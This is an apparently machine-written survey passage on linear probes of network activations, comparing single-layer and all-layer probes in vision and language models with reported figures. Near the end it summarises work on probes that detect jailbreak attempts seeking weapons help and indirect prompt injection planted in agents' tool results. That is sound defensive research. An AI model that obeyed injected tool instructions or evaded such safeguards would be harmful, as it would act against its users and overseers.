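The theorem is correct, but mutual information doesn't measure what a linear probe can use. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion. Whether the photograph shows a lion is at most one bit of information, and a printout of the file's bytes contains that bit too, but a person who had only the printout could not extract it quickly.

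### Information that a linear probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace unlimited computing power with a fixed set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about Y after seeing X is the lowest average loss that a predictor f in this set can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ P_f(Y | X)

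The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with not seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V-information equals mutual information if the set V contains every possible predictor. With a smaller set, processing the input can increase V-information. Xu and colleagues give encryption as an example. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any label, because unlimited computing power could recover one from the other, but an ordinary text classifier can use only the plain text.

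The earlier exclusive-or example shows how joining layers can help. Suppose layer 1 contains two units, x and y, and the property is present when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose also that layer 2 contains only the unit a, which is 1 when x and y are both 1.

| Input to the probe | Mutual information | Usable by a linear probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Layer 2 | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.75 |
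| Both layers | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1.00 |

Layer 1 contains all the information, but a linear probe can't use it. Layer 2 has lost some of that information but contains the combination that the probe was missing. A linear probe that reads both layers can classify perfectly, although it has to compute the final combination itself because neither layer contains it.

*Conditional probing* (2021) proposes a way to measure what one layer adds to another. The researcher trains one probe on both layers joined and another with the layer being tested replaced by a constant, then compares the two. In one example, layer 1 adds 0.69 bits to layer 2, even though a linear probe can't use layer 1 by itself.

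A rising score therefore doesn't mean that the network has gained information. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) points out that a linear probe's estimate of the information can increase with depth while the true amount falls. Later layers can make the remaining information easier to read, but they can't restore information that the network has already lost.

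With unlimited training data, a linear probe on joined layers would never do worse than one on the best single layer, because it could give every other layer a weight of zero. With limited data it can do worse, because it has to learn which layers to ignore. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information for a learner that has seen a limited number of examples, and proves that the data processing inequality fails for this measure too.

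### What one token position contains

The objection also depends on the probe reading all of each layer, but in a language model, the probe often reads only the last token position. The data processing inequality applies to the activations at all positions together, not to one position by itself, because attention can bring in information from other positions.

For example, the embedding at the last position depends only on the last token and possibly its position. If every text in a dataset ends with a full stop, a probe on this embedding can't learn anything about the earlier words, but a probe at the same position a few layers later can.

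In theory, the final vector at the last token retains all the information in the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts give different final vectors at the last token with probability one, for a model that starts from random weights and learns by gradient descent. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same vector.

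But a vector can identify a prompt without making its properties easy to read. Nikolaou and colleagues also present an algorithm that reconstructs the text from one layer's vectors at every position. Working from left to right, it tries candidates for each token until the model produces a matching vector. They leave to future work an efficient method that uses only the last vector. A linear probe is far more limited than this search, so the choice of layers can matter a great deal even if the final vector determines the whole prompt.

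### From fine-tuning to a weighted sum of activations

The best-known argument for reading every layer comes from Head2Toe, a method for image classifiers that Evci and colleagues introduced in 2022. Researchers often adapt a network to a new task by fine-tuning, which continues training all of its weights. This usually works better than training a linear classifier on the last layer, even with few examples, which is surprising because fine-tuning adjusts many more weights. Evci and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning mostly uses features already present in earlier layers. If so, a linear classifier could read those features directly.

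Their argument starts from the network's output F(x; w) for an input x, where w stands for all its weights. Each weight wᵢⱼ connects an activation hᵢ to a unit j in the next layer, whose total before its activation function is

zⱼ = w₁ⱼh₁ + w₂ⱼh₂ + …

Fine-tuning changes each weight by a small amount Δwᵢⱼ. To first order, the output changes by the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that weight:

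F(x; w + Δw) ≈ F(x; w) + Σᵢⱼ (∂F/∂wᵢⱼ) Δwᵢⱼ

A weight affects the output only through zⱼ, and changing wᵢⱼ by a small amount changes zⱼ by hᵢ times as much. By the chain rule, ∂F/∂wᵢⱼ = hᵢ (∂F/∂zⱼ). Collecting the terms for each activation gives

F(x; w + Δw) ≈ F(x; w) + Σᵢ cᵢ(x) hᵢ, where cᵢ(x) = Σⱼ (∂F/∂zⱼ) Δwᵢⱼ

A fine-tuned network is approximately the original network plus a weighted sum of the original network's activations across every layer, which looks like a whole-network probe.

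The coefficient cᵢ(x) depends on the input, whereas a linear probe has a fixed weight for each activation. Suppose the network's output is a single unit, ReLU(z), and fine-tuning raises that unit's weight on h₁ by 0.1. For an input with h₁ = 2 and z = 1, the output rises by 0.2. For an input with the same h₁ but z = −1, z rises to −0.8 and the output stays at zero. The coefficient of h₁ is 0.1 for the first input and 0 for the second, so no single weight can match both.

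Evci and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods are approximately equivalent only if the coefficients of the most relevant activations are about the same for every input. The approximation also fails if fine-tuning changes the weights a lot. They cite earlier work that found these changes are usually small, but the derivation is more useful as a reason to try the method than as a prediction of how well it will work.

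### The method and its results

Head2Toe begins by recording a frozen network's activations, which Evci and colleagues did at 52 points in ResNet-50. They pooled each layer by averaging over patches of the image, so that large layers didn't contribute far more numbers than small ones. A layer with 128 channels on a 20 × 20 grid, for example, contributes 512 numbers if each channel is averaged over four 10 × 10 patches. Joining the pooled layers of ResNet-50 gave a vector with between 30,440 and 1.7 million coordinates, depending on the pooling.

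They scaled the layers, selected activations with the group lasso and retrained, as the section on overfitting explains. The share of activations they kept varied by task. It was 0.1 per cent of 467,688, or about 470, for a task that involves judging distances in computer-generated scenes, and as much as 20 per cent for others.

The test was VTAB-1k, a collection of 19 image-classification tasks with 1,000 training examples each. The tasks include recognising pet breeds, classifying satellite images and counting objects in computer-generated scenes. Evci and colleagues used two networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. One was ResNet-50, and the other was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and treats them as tokens. The mean accuracies over the 19 tasks were:

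| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the last layer | 57.0% | 52.8% |
| All layers, ridge penalty | 63.3% | 61.8% |
| All layers, lasso | 64.6% | 62.4% |
| All layers, group lasso | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| Head2Toe | 65.8% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 63.6% | 63.2% |
| Training a new network from scratch | 42.1% | 32.8% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the other layers. With ResNet-50, combining the layers' activations in one classifier with an ordinary regularization penalty raised accuracy by 6.3 to 7.6 percentage points, and selecting which activations to use added another 1.2 to 2.5 points.

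On average, Head2Toe slightly outperformed fine-tuning with about 0.6 per cent of the training computation. The comparison somewhat favours Head2Toe, because Evci and colleagues tried 24 settings for it and only four for fine-tuning, which took much more computation. Results also varied widely between tasks. With ResNet-50, Head2Toe did better on 15 of the 19 tasks, but it scored only 64.9 per cent on locating a shape in an image, compared with 94.8 per cent for fine-tuning. Training from scratch scored 87.9 per cent, so the joined vector was missing something that a new network could learn from only 1,000 examples. Averaging over patches may have removed some information about position.

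### How much of the gain comes from depth

A joined vector has more coordinates than the last layer, which could improve accuracy by itself. To check this, Evci and colleagues joined the 2,048 activations of ResNet-50's last layer with a similar number from one other layer. Using the best additional layer for each task improved accuracy by an average of 3.5 per cent. As a control, they joined the last layers of two ResNet-50s trained from different random starting points, which gave a vector of the same width. The control was about 1 per cent less accurate than the vector with the additional layer.

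This is a demanding control, because running a second network doubles the computation and combining independently trained networks usually improves accuracy. But the researchers chose the additional layer by its test accuracy, which inflates the result, and they made no such choice for the control. The difference is only 1 per cent, so this selection could explain much of it. It is safer to conclude that another layer of the same network helped about as much as a second network. Evci and colleagues report no control as wide as the full joined vector.

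Some of the gain also came from reading more positions. A vision transformer has an extra token, the class token, whose final vector summarizes the image. The last-layer classifier for ViT-B/16 used only this vector, while Head2Toe used averages over groups of tokens. When Evci and colleagues limited Head2Toe to the class token in every layer, its mean accuracy was 57.3 per cent. Joining the layers for that token alone therefore added 4.5 points, and including the other tokens added another 6.0. The other tokens helped most on the computer-generated and similar tasks, many of which involve position, distance or angle.

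Evci and colleagues also compared choosing individual activations with choosing whole layers. For the same number of activations, choosing them individually worked better on average and on nearly every task, even though choosing layers involves fewer decisions and so might be expected to overfit less. The best results came from keeping about 1,000 of 29,800 activations. These results suggest the useful information was spread over several layers, each of which also contained many activations that didn't help.

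### Why the gains depend on the task

The final layers of a network keep the information needed for its original task and can discard the rest. For example, the final layers of a network trained to name the main object in a photograph may not preserve the object's exact position or the digits on a house. Earlier layers may still contain this information, so reading them should help most on tasks unlike the original one.

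Evci and colleagues measured similarity by domain affinity, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the last layer minus that of a network trained from scratch. A negative value means that the pretrained last layer was worse than starting over. For ResNet-50, some of the results were:

| Task | Domain affinity | Last layer | Head2Toe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a shape | −47.5 | 40.4% | 64.9% | +24.5 |
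| Judging distance in generated scenes | −14.9 | 39.9% | 59.5% | +19.6 |
| Reading house numbers | −11.8 | 47.5% | 84.1% | +36.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 37.5 | 48.5% | 47.1% | −1.4 |
| Recognising pet breeds | 74.1 | 87.4% | 87.6% | +0.2 |

In the experiment with one added layer, the correlation between domain affinity and the gain was −0.75. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a low score for the last layer both lowers the affinity and leaves more room for improvement. But affinities computed with ViT-B/16 rank the tasks in nearly the same order, so the measure reflects more than chance variation in ResNet-50's scores.

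Evci and colleagues also claim that Head2Toe outperforms fine-tuning on tasks far from the original one. Their ResNet-50 results only partly support this, because fine-tuning was better on the three tasks with the lowest affinity.

#### Where joining layers hurt

On CIFAR-100, joining all of ResNet-50's layers with a ridge penalty lowered accuracy from 48.5 to 44.7 per cent. The same method also did worse than the last layer alone on five other tasks, including one with 397 kinds of scene, where accuracy fell from 34.4 to 31.9 per cent. The 1,000 images included only ten per class for CIFAR-100 and two or three per class for the scenes. The last layer already suited these photographs, and the other layers mostly gave the classifier more ways to overfit.

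The penalty affected the outcome. With the lasso, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 50.8 per cent, so the other layers helped when the classifier could ignore most of their activations. The researchers tried only a few penalty strengths, and a stronger ridge penalty might have avoided the loss of accuracy. With ViT-B/16, joining the layers with a ridge penalty raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 55.0 to 57.3 per cent.

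### Evidence from newer vision models

The comparison with the last layer doesn't show whether one well-chosen layer would do as well as many. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) trained nearly 90,000 linear probes on 15 vision models and 18 datasets. Each probe read one place in the network, and all averaged over the image patches in the same way. The best place was often somewhere other than the residual stream after the final layer, which is the usual choice, and using the best place improved accuracy by several points on some datasets.

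The type of activation mattered at least as much as depth. The hidden units of a feed-forward block were the best activations to read in 64.8 per cent of the model–dataset pairs. Choosing the best layer of the residual stream achieved 31.9 per cent of the maximum gain on average, while reading the final block's hidden units achieved 41.9 per cent. Head2Toe also reads hidden units in ViT-B/16, and the last-layer classifier doesn't, so some of Head2Toe's advantage with that model may not come from reading several depths.

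Odonnat and colleagues also found larger gains on harder datasets. The correlation between the gain and the usual probe's average error was 0.87, which they note agrees with Head2Toe. But as with domain affinity, there is little to gain on a dataset where the usual probe is already 99 per cent accurate. Their experiment with corrupted images is better evidence. They trained probes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on versions with noise, blur or other damage. As the damage increased, the gain grew and the best layer was earlier in the network.

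Other studies also find that the last layers are less robust. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) attributes their weaker performance in vision transformers to the mismatch between pretraining data and the new task. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that intermediate layers often generalised better than the penultimate one when a classifier's test data differed from its training data. In both cases, however, a researcher could get the benefit by reading a single earlier layer.

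The benefit may also shrink as models improve. In Odonnat and colleagues' study, choosing the best place removed 15.7 per cent of the errors for the models with the least pretraining data and 7.6 per cent for those with the most. The models also differed in other ways, so the amount of data may not be the cause.

#### Joined layers against the best single layer

In *Vertical Fusion*, Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026) compared joined layers directly with the best single layer. They used DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images, and first trained a separate small nonlinear probe on the class token of each of its 12 layers. Across 16 datasets, between 18 and 76 per cent of the images that the last layer's probe misclassified were classified correctly by at least one other layer's probe.

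These percentages overstate what the other layers can contribute, because nobody knows in advance which probe to trust. With only two classes, at least one of 11 probes guessing independently would almost always be correct. On the two-class dataset, a set of tissue images, other layers "recovered" 69 per cent of the errors, but Di Salvo and colleagues' best method improved on the best single layer by only 0.3 points.

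That method, VFusion, joins the class tokens of all the layers and trains a network to compress them into 256 numbers before classifying. The mean accuracies over the 16 datasets were:

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single layer | 89.5% |
| Layer ensemble, average of the predictions | 88.4% |
| Layer ensemble, learned weights | 89.7% |
| Joined layers, mixture of experts | 89.6% |
| Joined layers, VFusion | 91.4% |

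The mixture of experts also received the joined vector, but sent each image to only a few of its small classifiers, and it did no better than one good layer. The result therefore depended on how the classifier combined the layers, not just on having them all. VFusion's gains were largest for traffic signs and aircraft models, at about 7 points each. On five other datasets that tested changed conditions or unusual subgroups, its lead over the best layer averaged 0.8 points.

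VFusion is nonlinear and has a much larger classifier than the single-layer probes, so its results don't show that a linear whole-network probe would beat the best layer. Di Salvo and colleagues attribute the gains to layers repeating slightly different versions of the same signal, rather than specialising in different things. They found that the layers tended to make similar predictions, even when wrong, and that recovery was higher on datasets where the layers disagreed less. Using only the later half of the layers lowered performance by just 0.3 points on the nine hardest datasets.

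### What the selected activations mean

These accuracy gains show that activations outside the final layer contain information a classifier can use, but not what any selected activation responds to or whether the network relied on it for its original task.

Head2Toe's relevance scores tracked usefulness for prediction. When Evci and colleagues ranked activations by score and trained classifiers on successive blocks of 2,048, accuracy fell steadily from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The selected activations also varied with the task. Most pairs of tasks shared less than 20 per cent of their selected activations, and the most similar pairs shared about 40 per cent.

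Evci and colleagues found that classifiers for flower species and pet breeds were sometimes more accurate when trained on activations selected for a different task, such as judging the camera's height in photographs of toys. The activations selected for flowers may therefore not be the network's flower detectors.

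## One layer, several layers or all layers in language models

On ordinary test data, linear probes that read every layer of a language model have usually done about as well as probes on one well-chosen layer. Researchers at Anthropic report a clearer gain from using every layer to detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Even without a gain in accuracy, combining layers could be worthwhile if it means the researcher doesn't have to choose one, or if the probe holds up better on new data or after the model changes. Evidence for one of these benefits isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

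### Four designs

Let h_ℓ be the activation vector of layer ℓ, pooled over the tokens of a text. A probe on one chosen layer has the score

w·h_ℓ + b

A probe on joined layers has a weight vector for each layer and fits them all together:

w₀·h₀ + w₁·h₁ + … + w_(L−1)·h_(L−1) + b

A layer ensemble first fits a separate probe on each layer, with the score s_ℓ = w_ℓ·h_ℓ + b_ℓ. A second step then chooses how much each score counts:

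c₀s₀ + c₁s₁ + … + c_(L−1)s_(L−1)

A learned aggregator computes its weights from the text's own activations. In a simple version, token t gets the weight α_ℓt within layer ℓ, and the layer as a whole gets the weight β_ℓ:

w·(Σ_ℓ β_ℓ Σ_t α_ℓt h_ℓt) + b

A late layer of the residual stream contains much of what the earlier layers added, but only as part of a sum. Suppose a property shows in what layers 6 to 12 add to the stream. This addition equals h₁₂ − h₅, so a joined probe can read it by giving the two layers opposite weights. A probe on layer 12 alone receives only the sum of h₅ and this addition.

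The layer ensemble's final score is a weighted sum of all the activations, like the joined probe's, but the weights are fitted differently. In the earlier example, neuron A carries a signal hidden by noise and neuron B carries only the noise. If A is in layer 5 and B is in layer 12, layer 12's probe gives B little or no weight, because B doesn't help predict the label from that layer alone. The second step receives only the layer's score, so it can't recover B's activation, whereas a joined probe can learn to subtract B from A.

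But a joined probe with a very strong ridge penalty also loses this ability. Its weights become proportional to the differences between the class averages, which are the same whether the layers are fitted together or separately. The probe then amounts to a sum of separately fitted probes.

An ensemble can do better than a joined probe when few layers carry the signal. In the earlier invented case, where only one of 32 layers carried a signal, the joined probe had an AUROC of 0.54 and a probe on that layer alone had 0.69. An ensemble could get close to 0.69 by giving the other 31 scores almost no weight. The second step, which sets these weights, needs examples that the layer probes did not train on, because even a probe on a pure-noise layer fits its own training examples almost perfectly.

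A learned aggregator can concentrate on the few tokens that matter in a long text. But in the simple version above, every layer shares the same vector w and no β is negative, so the aggregator can't subtract one layer from another. More elaborate versions avoid this limit by transforming each layer first.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the four designs compare as follows:

| Design | Numbers to fit | Can cancel noise between layers | Can weight tokens by content |
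|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 4,097 | No | No |
| Joined layers | 131,073 | Yes | No |
| Layer ensemble | 131,136, mostly in 32 separate fits | No | No |
| Simple learned aggregator | 139,265 | No | Yes |

### All layers against one late layer

Bakker and Louizos compared the first two designs on six open chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their single-layer probe read the layer four-fifths of the way through each model. In one set of tasks, the probe had to predict the correct answer to a multiple-choice question from the activations just before the model answered, after training on about 470 to 600 questions. In another, it had to predict whether Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, would label the model's reply unsafe. The AUROCs, averaged over the models, were:

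| Dataset | One layer | All layers, same penalty | All layers, penalty 100 times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| MMLU, two options | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.952 |
| SciQ, two options | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| TruthfulQA, four options | 0.855 | 0.843 | 0.858 |
| MMLU, four options | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.942 |
| SciQ, four options | 0.982 | 0.981 | 0.983 |
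| BeaverTails, unsafe replies | 0.965 | 0.961 | |
| Toxic-chat, unsafe replies | 0.886 | 0.892 | |

With the same penalty, the joined and single-layer probes scored nearly the same. With the stronger penalty, the joined probe scored higher on all six question sets, but by at most 0.008. The single-layer probe was not trained with the stronger penalty, which might have helped it too, so this small lead may come from the penalty rather than the additional layers.

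The choice of layer may also have affected the comparison. Bakker and Louizos say they chose a depth of four-fifths in advance, but they justify it with charts of test scores at each depth. If those scores influenced the choice, the single-layer probe had a slight advantage. The same charts show that joining all the layers was mainly an improvement over using a shallow layer.

A joined probe for Llama-3.1-8B has more than 200 weights per training example, yet it did not do noticeably worse than the single-layer probe. This resembles the earlier invented example of 32 identical layers, where the extra coordinates made no difference. Much of the information in the residual stream carries over from layer to layer, so real layers may be more like copies of each other than like independent evidence or noise.

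The result was different for nonlinear probes, which did worse with all layers than with one. Bakker and Louizos trained small networks with 64 hidden units to detect unsafe replies. The AUROC fell from 0.925 with one layer to 0.847 with all layers on BeaverTails, and from 0.835 to 0.729 on Toxic-chat. For Llama-3.1-8B, joining the layers raises the number of weights into the hidden units from about 260,000 to 8.4 million, with only 600 training examples. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the longer input may need different regularisation, but they did not test this.

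### Anchored probes

The main method in the same study replaces the joined vector with a short list of angles. The researcher picks k reference examples, called anchors, from the training data and records the whole-network vector of each one. A new text x is then described by its angle to every anchor a:

angle(x, a) = arccos( g(x)·g(a) / (|g(x)| |g(a)|) )

A linear probe is trained on these k numbers. Bakker and Louizos used 300 anchors for the question sets and for mathematics, and 600 for unsafe replies.

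For example, suppose the whole-network vector is (3, 4) and the two anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vector makes angles of 53.1° and 36.9° with them. Another model might represent the same three texts with its axes rotated by a quarter turn, as (−4, 3), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Every coordinate is different, but the angles are the same. A probe trained on the first model's angles would therefore also work on the second.

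An ordinary probe doesn't transfer this way. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so a researcher can apply one model's probe directly to the other. On the question tasks, these transfers had a mean AUROC of 0.480, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.940 for anchored probes on all layers.

Anchored probes also did well on the model they were trained on. In the mathematics task, probes used the first 128 tokens of a model's solution to predict whether the final answer would be correct. The anchored probe on all layers had an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.779 for the ordinary single-layer probe. The anchored probe did worse on unsafe replies, with 0.949 against 0.965 on BeaverTails and 0.875 against 0.886 on Toxic-chat.

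These comparisons don't isolate the effect of using more layers, because the two probes also differ in other ways. Anchoring reduces thousands of coordinates to a few hundred, discards the vectors' lengths and applies a nonlinear function. For the mathematics task, Bakker and Louizos also report an AUROC of 0.816 for an anchored probe on a single layer. Anchoring one layer therefore accounts for 0.037 of the 0.039 gain, and adding all the other layers accounts for only 0.002.

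The joined angle may also depend on fewer layers than it seems to. Bakker and Louizos joined the layers without rescaling them, so the layers with the longest activation vectors, often the late ones, affect the angle most. Comparing "all layers" with "one late layer" may then largely mean comparing late layers with each other.

### Detecting jailbreaks

The clearest reported advantage for reading every layer comes from Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the joined layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe gives a score at every token, so it can stop a reply while the model is still writing it.

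The training labels apply to whole conversations, but the opening of a harmful conversation may be harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over windows of 16 tokens and give each window a weight in the loss:

weight of window t = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

where z_t is the window's average score. If three windows score −2, −2 and 3, the last gets 98.7 per cent of the weight. The probe can then treat the first two as harmless without a large penalty, even though the conversation's label is "harmful".

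Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 conversations in which people tried to obtain dangerous information. They set the threshold so that it would refuse 0.1 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats. When the probe read all layers, about 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse, and the researchers call the improvement from reading many layers substantial.

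Several differences could explain why this result is more favourable than Bakker and Louizos's, but no published experiment separates them. People had designed the attacks to evade detection, which may make a signal in any one layer less reliable. The threshold was also very strict, and probes with similar AUROCs can differ more at strict thresholds. On BeaverTails, for example, Bakker and Louizos found that the ordinary and anchored probes differed by only 0.016 in AUROC, but by 4 percentage points in the share of unsafe replies caught at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. A larger training set might also let a joined probe learn combinations that it couldn't learn from 600 examples.

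### Combining the results of separate layers

In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) use a design between an ensemble and a joined probe. They train a predictor on each layer and extract from it the few directions that matter most for the label. They then measure each text's activations along those directions, join the measurements from all layers, and train a final predictor on them. The final predictor receives m numbers from each layer, one per direction, instead of the single score used in an ensemble or the full activation vector used in a joined probe.

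The predictors tested were logistic regression, linear regression and recursive feature machines (RFMs). An RFM is a nonlinear predictor that compares a new example with the training examples. After each fit, it measures which directions in the activations most affect its predictions and gives those directions more influence in the next fit.

The table shows their results for detecting hallucinations (false statements by a model) from the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B. In each pair of rows, the final predictor is the same kind as the predictors on the layers. For HaluEval-Wild, the task was instead to sort user questions into six types that tend to cause hallucinations.

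| Predictor | HaluEval | HaluEval, general questions | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, best layer | 92.8% | 71.0% | 57.8% | 67.9% |
| Logistic, all layers | 93.5% | 81.8% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| Linear, best layer | 92.0% | 78.6% | 62.6% | 68.6% |
| Linear, all layers | 92.9% | 84.0% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
| RFM, best layer | 91.6% | 82.0% | 63.9% | 70.2% |
| RFM, all layers | 93.8% | 83.7% | 68.4% | 64.5% |

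With every kind of predictor, combining layers raised accuracy on the first three datasets and lowered it on the fourth. The results on the first two datasets are more reliable because their reported uncertainties are at most 0.5 points. The uncertainties on the other two range from about 3 to 9 points, as large as many of the differences in accuracy.

The 10.8-point gain for logistic regression on general questions probably overstates the value of adding layers. The single-layer probe had an F1 of only 0.244 there, which suggests it rarely flagged anything. Accuracy and F1 both depend on the threshold, so some of the gain may come from a better threshold rather than a better ranking of the examples. On HaluEval itself, the gain was between 0.7 and 2.2 points.

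### Learned aggregators

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained classifiers that combine all tokens and all layers of Llama-3.2-3B. First they reduce each layer's token vectors to one vector, and then they combine the layers' vectors into one. They compared three ways of doing both steps. The simplest takes the average or the maximum of each coordinate. The second is a scoring gate, which gives each vector x_i a weight based on its content:

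weight of x_i = exp(tanh(u·x_i)) / Σ_j exp(tanh(u·x_j))

where u is a trained vector. The third uses multi-head self-attention, which lets the vectors exchange information before the classifier averages them or takes their maximum. The results were:

| Method | Trained weights | ToxicChat (F1) | WildGuardMix (F1) | Emotion (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average or maximum | under 0.02 million | 73.5% | 82.8% | 69.2% |
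| Scoring gate | 0.1 million | 80.5% | 86.0% | 84.6% |
| Self-attention | 35 million | 84.5% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

The first two datasets test for toxic or harmful content, and the third for the emotion expressed in a text. The order was the same when Meyoyan and Del Corro trained on WildGuardMix and tested on ToxicChat, with F1 scores of 53.3, 64.8 and 72.9 per cent. Making the attention module larger did not help; a version with 283 million weights had an F1 score of 84.1 per cent on ToxicChat.

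All three methods read every layer, so the table shows that the way of combining activations matters, but not whether using many layers is better than using one. Some or all of the gain could come from weighting the tokens. The closest comparison between one layer and all layers is with SentriLlama, which cuts the same model off at a selected layer and trains a classifier there. SentriLlama was more accurate than the self-attention method on two sets of reviews, IMDB (95.8 against 95.2 per cent) and SST-2 (95.9 against 95.4), but less accurate on Emotion (82.2 against 87.7). The classifiers also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using more layers.

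The scoring gate can also favour some layers and tokens over others, but it can't pick out a single one. The tanh function keeps every score between −1 and 1, so no vector can get more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. With 29 layers, including the embedding, one layer can get at most 21 per cent of the weight. In a text of 500 tokens, one token can get at most 1.5 per cent.

Other aggregators treat the layers and tokens as the two dimensions of an image. One is ACT-ViT, a 2025 system by Guy Bar-Shalom and colleagues for detecting hallucinations. As Bakker and Louizos describe it, ACT-ViT shrinks the grid of activations by pooling and passes it to a vision transformer. Several language models can share the transformer, but each needs its own trained adapter. An anchored probe, by contrast, needs only a new model's activations on the anchors.

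### Avoiding the choice of a layer

The best layer can vary widely between models. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained a separate linear probe on each layer of eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes had to detect whether the latest tool result, such as an email or web page, contained instructions planted by an attacker. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, tasks and agent instructions that were all absent from training.

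The best layer was layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, 7 of 24 in Qwen3.5-2B, 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B and 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. In the other four models it came later. A fixed rule, such as reading the layer four-fifths of the way through, would therefore miss the best layer in several models. Missing it may matter little, because Dong and colleagues found that the signal usually extended over several neighbouring layers. They recommend using a small labelled dataset to choose the layer for each model.

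Choosing which layers to probe is harder when a researcher has no labels for the new model. Bakker and Louizos trained anchored probes on some models and applied them to another. They compared probes on all layers with probes on a single layer, which they chose using labelled data from the original models. In one task, the model classified its own reply as safe or unsafe by answering A or B, and a nonlinear probe with 64 hidden units predicted its answer. On replies to BeaverTails prompts, the probe's AUROC was 0.890 with all layers and 0.812 with the chosen layer.

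On the same task, a single-layer probe's performance was sensitive to its depth. With 256 hidden units, a probe at relative depth 0.85 reached an AUROC of 0.895 on the new models, but the AUROC fell to 0.775 at depth 0.80 and 0.746 at depth 0.90. Bakker and Louizos found the peak only by looking at the test results. The probe on all layers, which didn't rely on test results to choose a depth, had an AUROC of 0.852.

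In the mathematics task, however, choosing a layer worked better:

| Tokens of the solution read | All layers | One layer, chosen on the original models |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.749 | 0.783 |
| 128 | 0.780 | 0.785 |
| 256 | 0.767 | 0.784 |

Bakker and Louizos conclude that single-layer probes do not consistently outperform probes on all layers, which is true across their tasks. For mathematics, they base this on the results at 128 tokens, where the gap was smallest. Probing all layers is therefore a reasonable default when a layer can't be checked on the new model, but it can be somewhat less accurate.

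Neither design guarantees that a probe will transfer to another model. When Bakker and Louizos applied their mathematics probes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the all-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.524, barely above chance. A new probe trained on that model reached 0.787, so its activations contained the relevant information, but not in a form the transferred probe could use.

A researcher using a joined probe no longer has to choose a layer, but still has to choose how to scale the layers, how to pool the tokens and what penalty to use. The penalty needs to be chosen carefully. On TruthfulQA with four options, changing only the penalty moved the joined probe's AUROC between 0.843 and 0.858, a wider range than the gap between the joined probe and the single-layer probe at either extreme.

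### New data and updated models

Bakker and Louizos also tested whether probes kept working when the data changed. They trained probes on one set of questions and tested them on another, and did the same with the two collections of unsafe replies. In a third test, they kept the questions but shortened the prompt to the bare question and answer options. The model stayed the same in all three tests. The first two rows give average AUROCs, and the third gives the average change in AUROC:

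| Test | Ordinary probe, one layer | Anchored probe, one layer | Anchored probe, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New set of questions | 0.824 | 0.861 | 0.870 |
| New set of unsafe replies | 0.783 | 0.779 | 0.779 |
| Shorter prompt | −0.111 | −0.089 | −0.081 |

Anchored probes on all layers were more robust than ordinary probes in two of the three tests. In both, an anchored probe on only one layer achieved most of the improvement. Using the other layers as well added 0.009 on new questions and reduced the loss from the shorter prompt by 0.008.

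When the model itself changed, joining layers seemed to matter more. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on two Qwen2.5 models to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. They then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests and tested the old probes on the updated models. They used six layers, either with a separate probe for each or joined in one anchored probe. Averaged over four kinds of update, the changes in AUROC were:

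| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer | −0.092 | −0.060 |
| Anchored, one layer | −0.063 | −0.084 |
| Anchored, six layers joined | −0.036 | −0.005 |

Anchoring alone did not explain the improvement here, since single-layer anchored probes did worse than ordinary ones on the larger model. This is the best evidence that using several layers makes a probe more stable.

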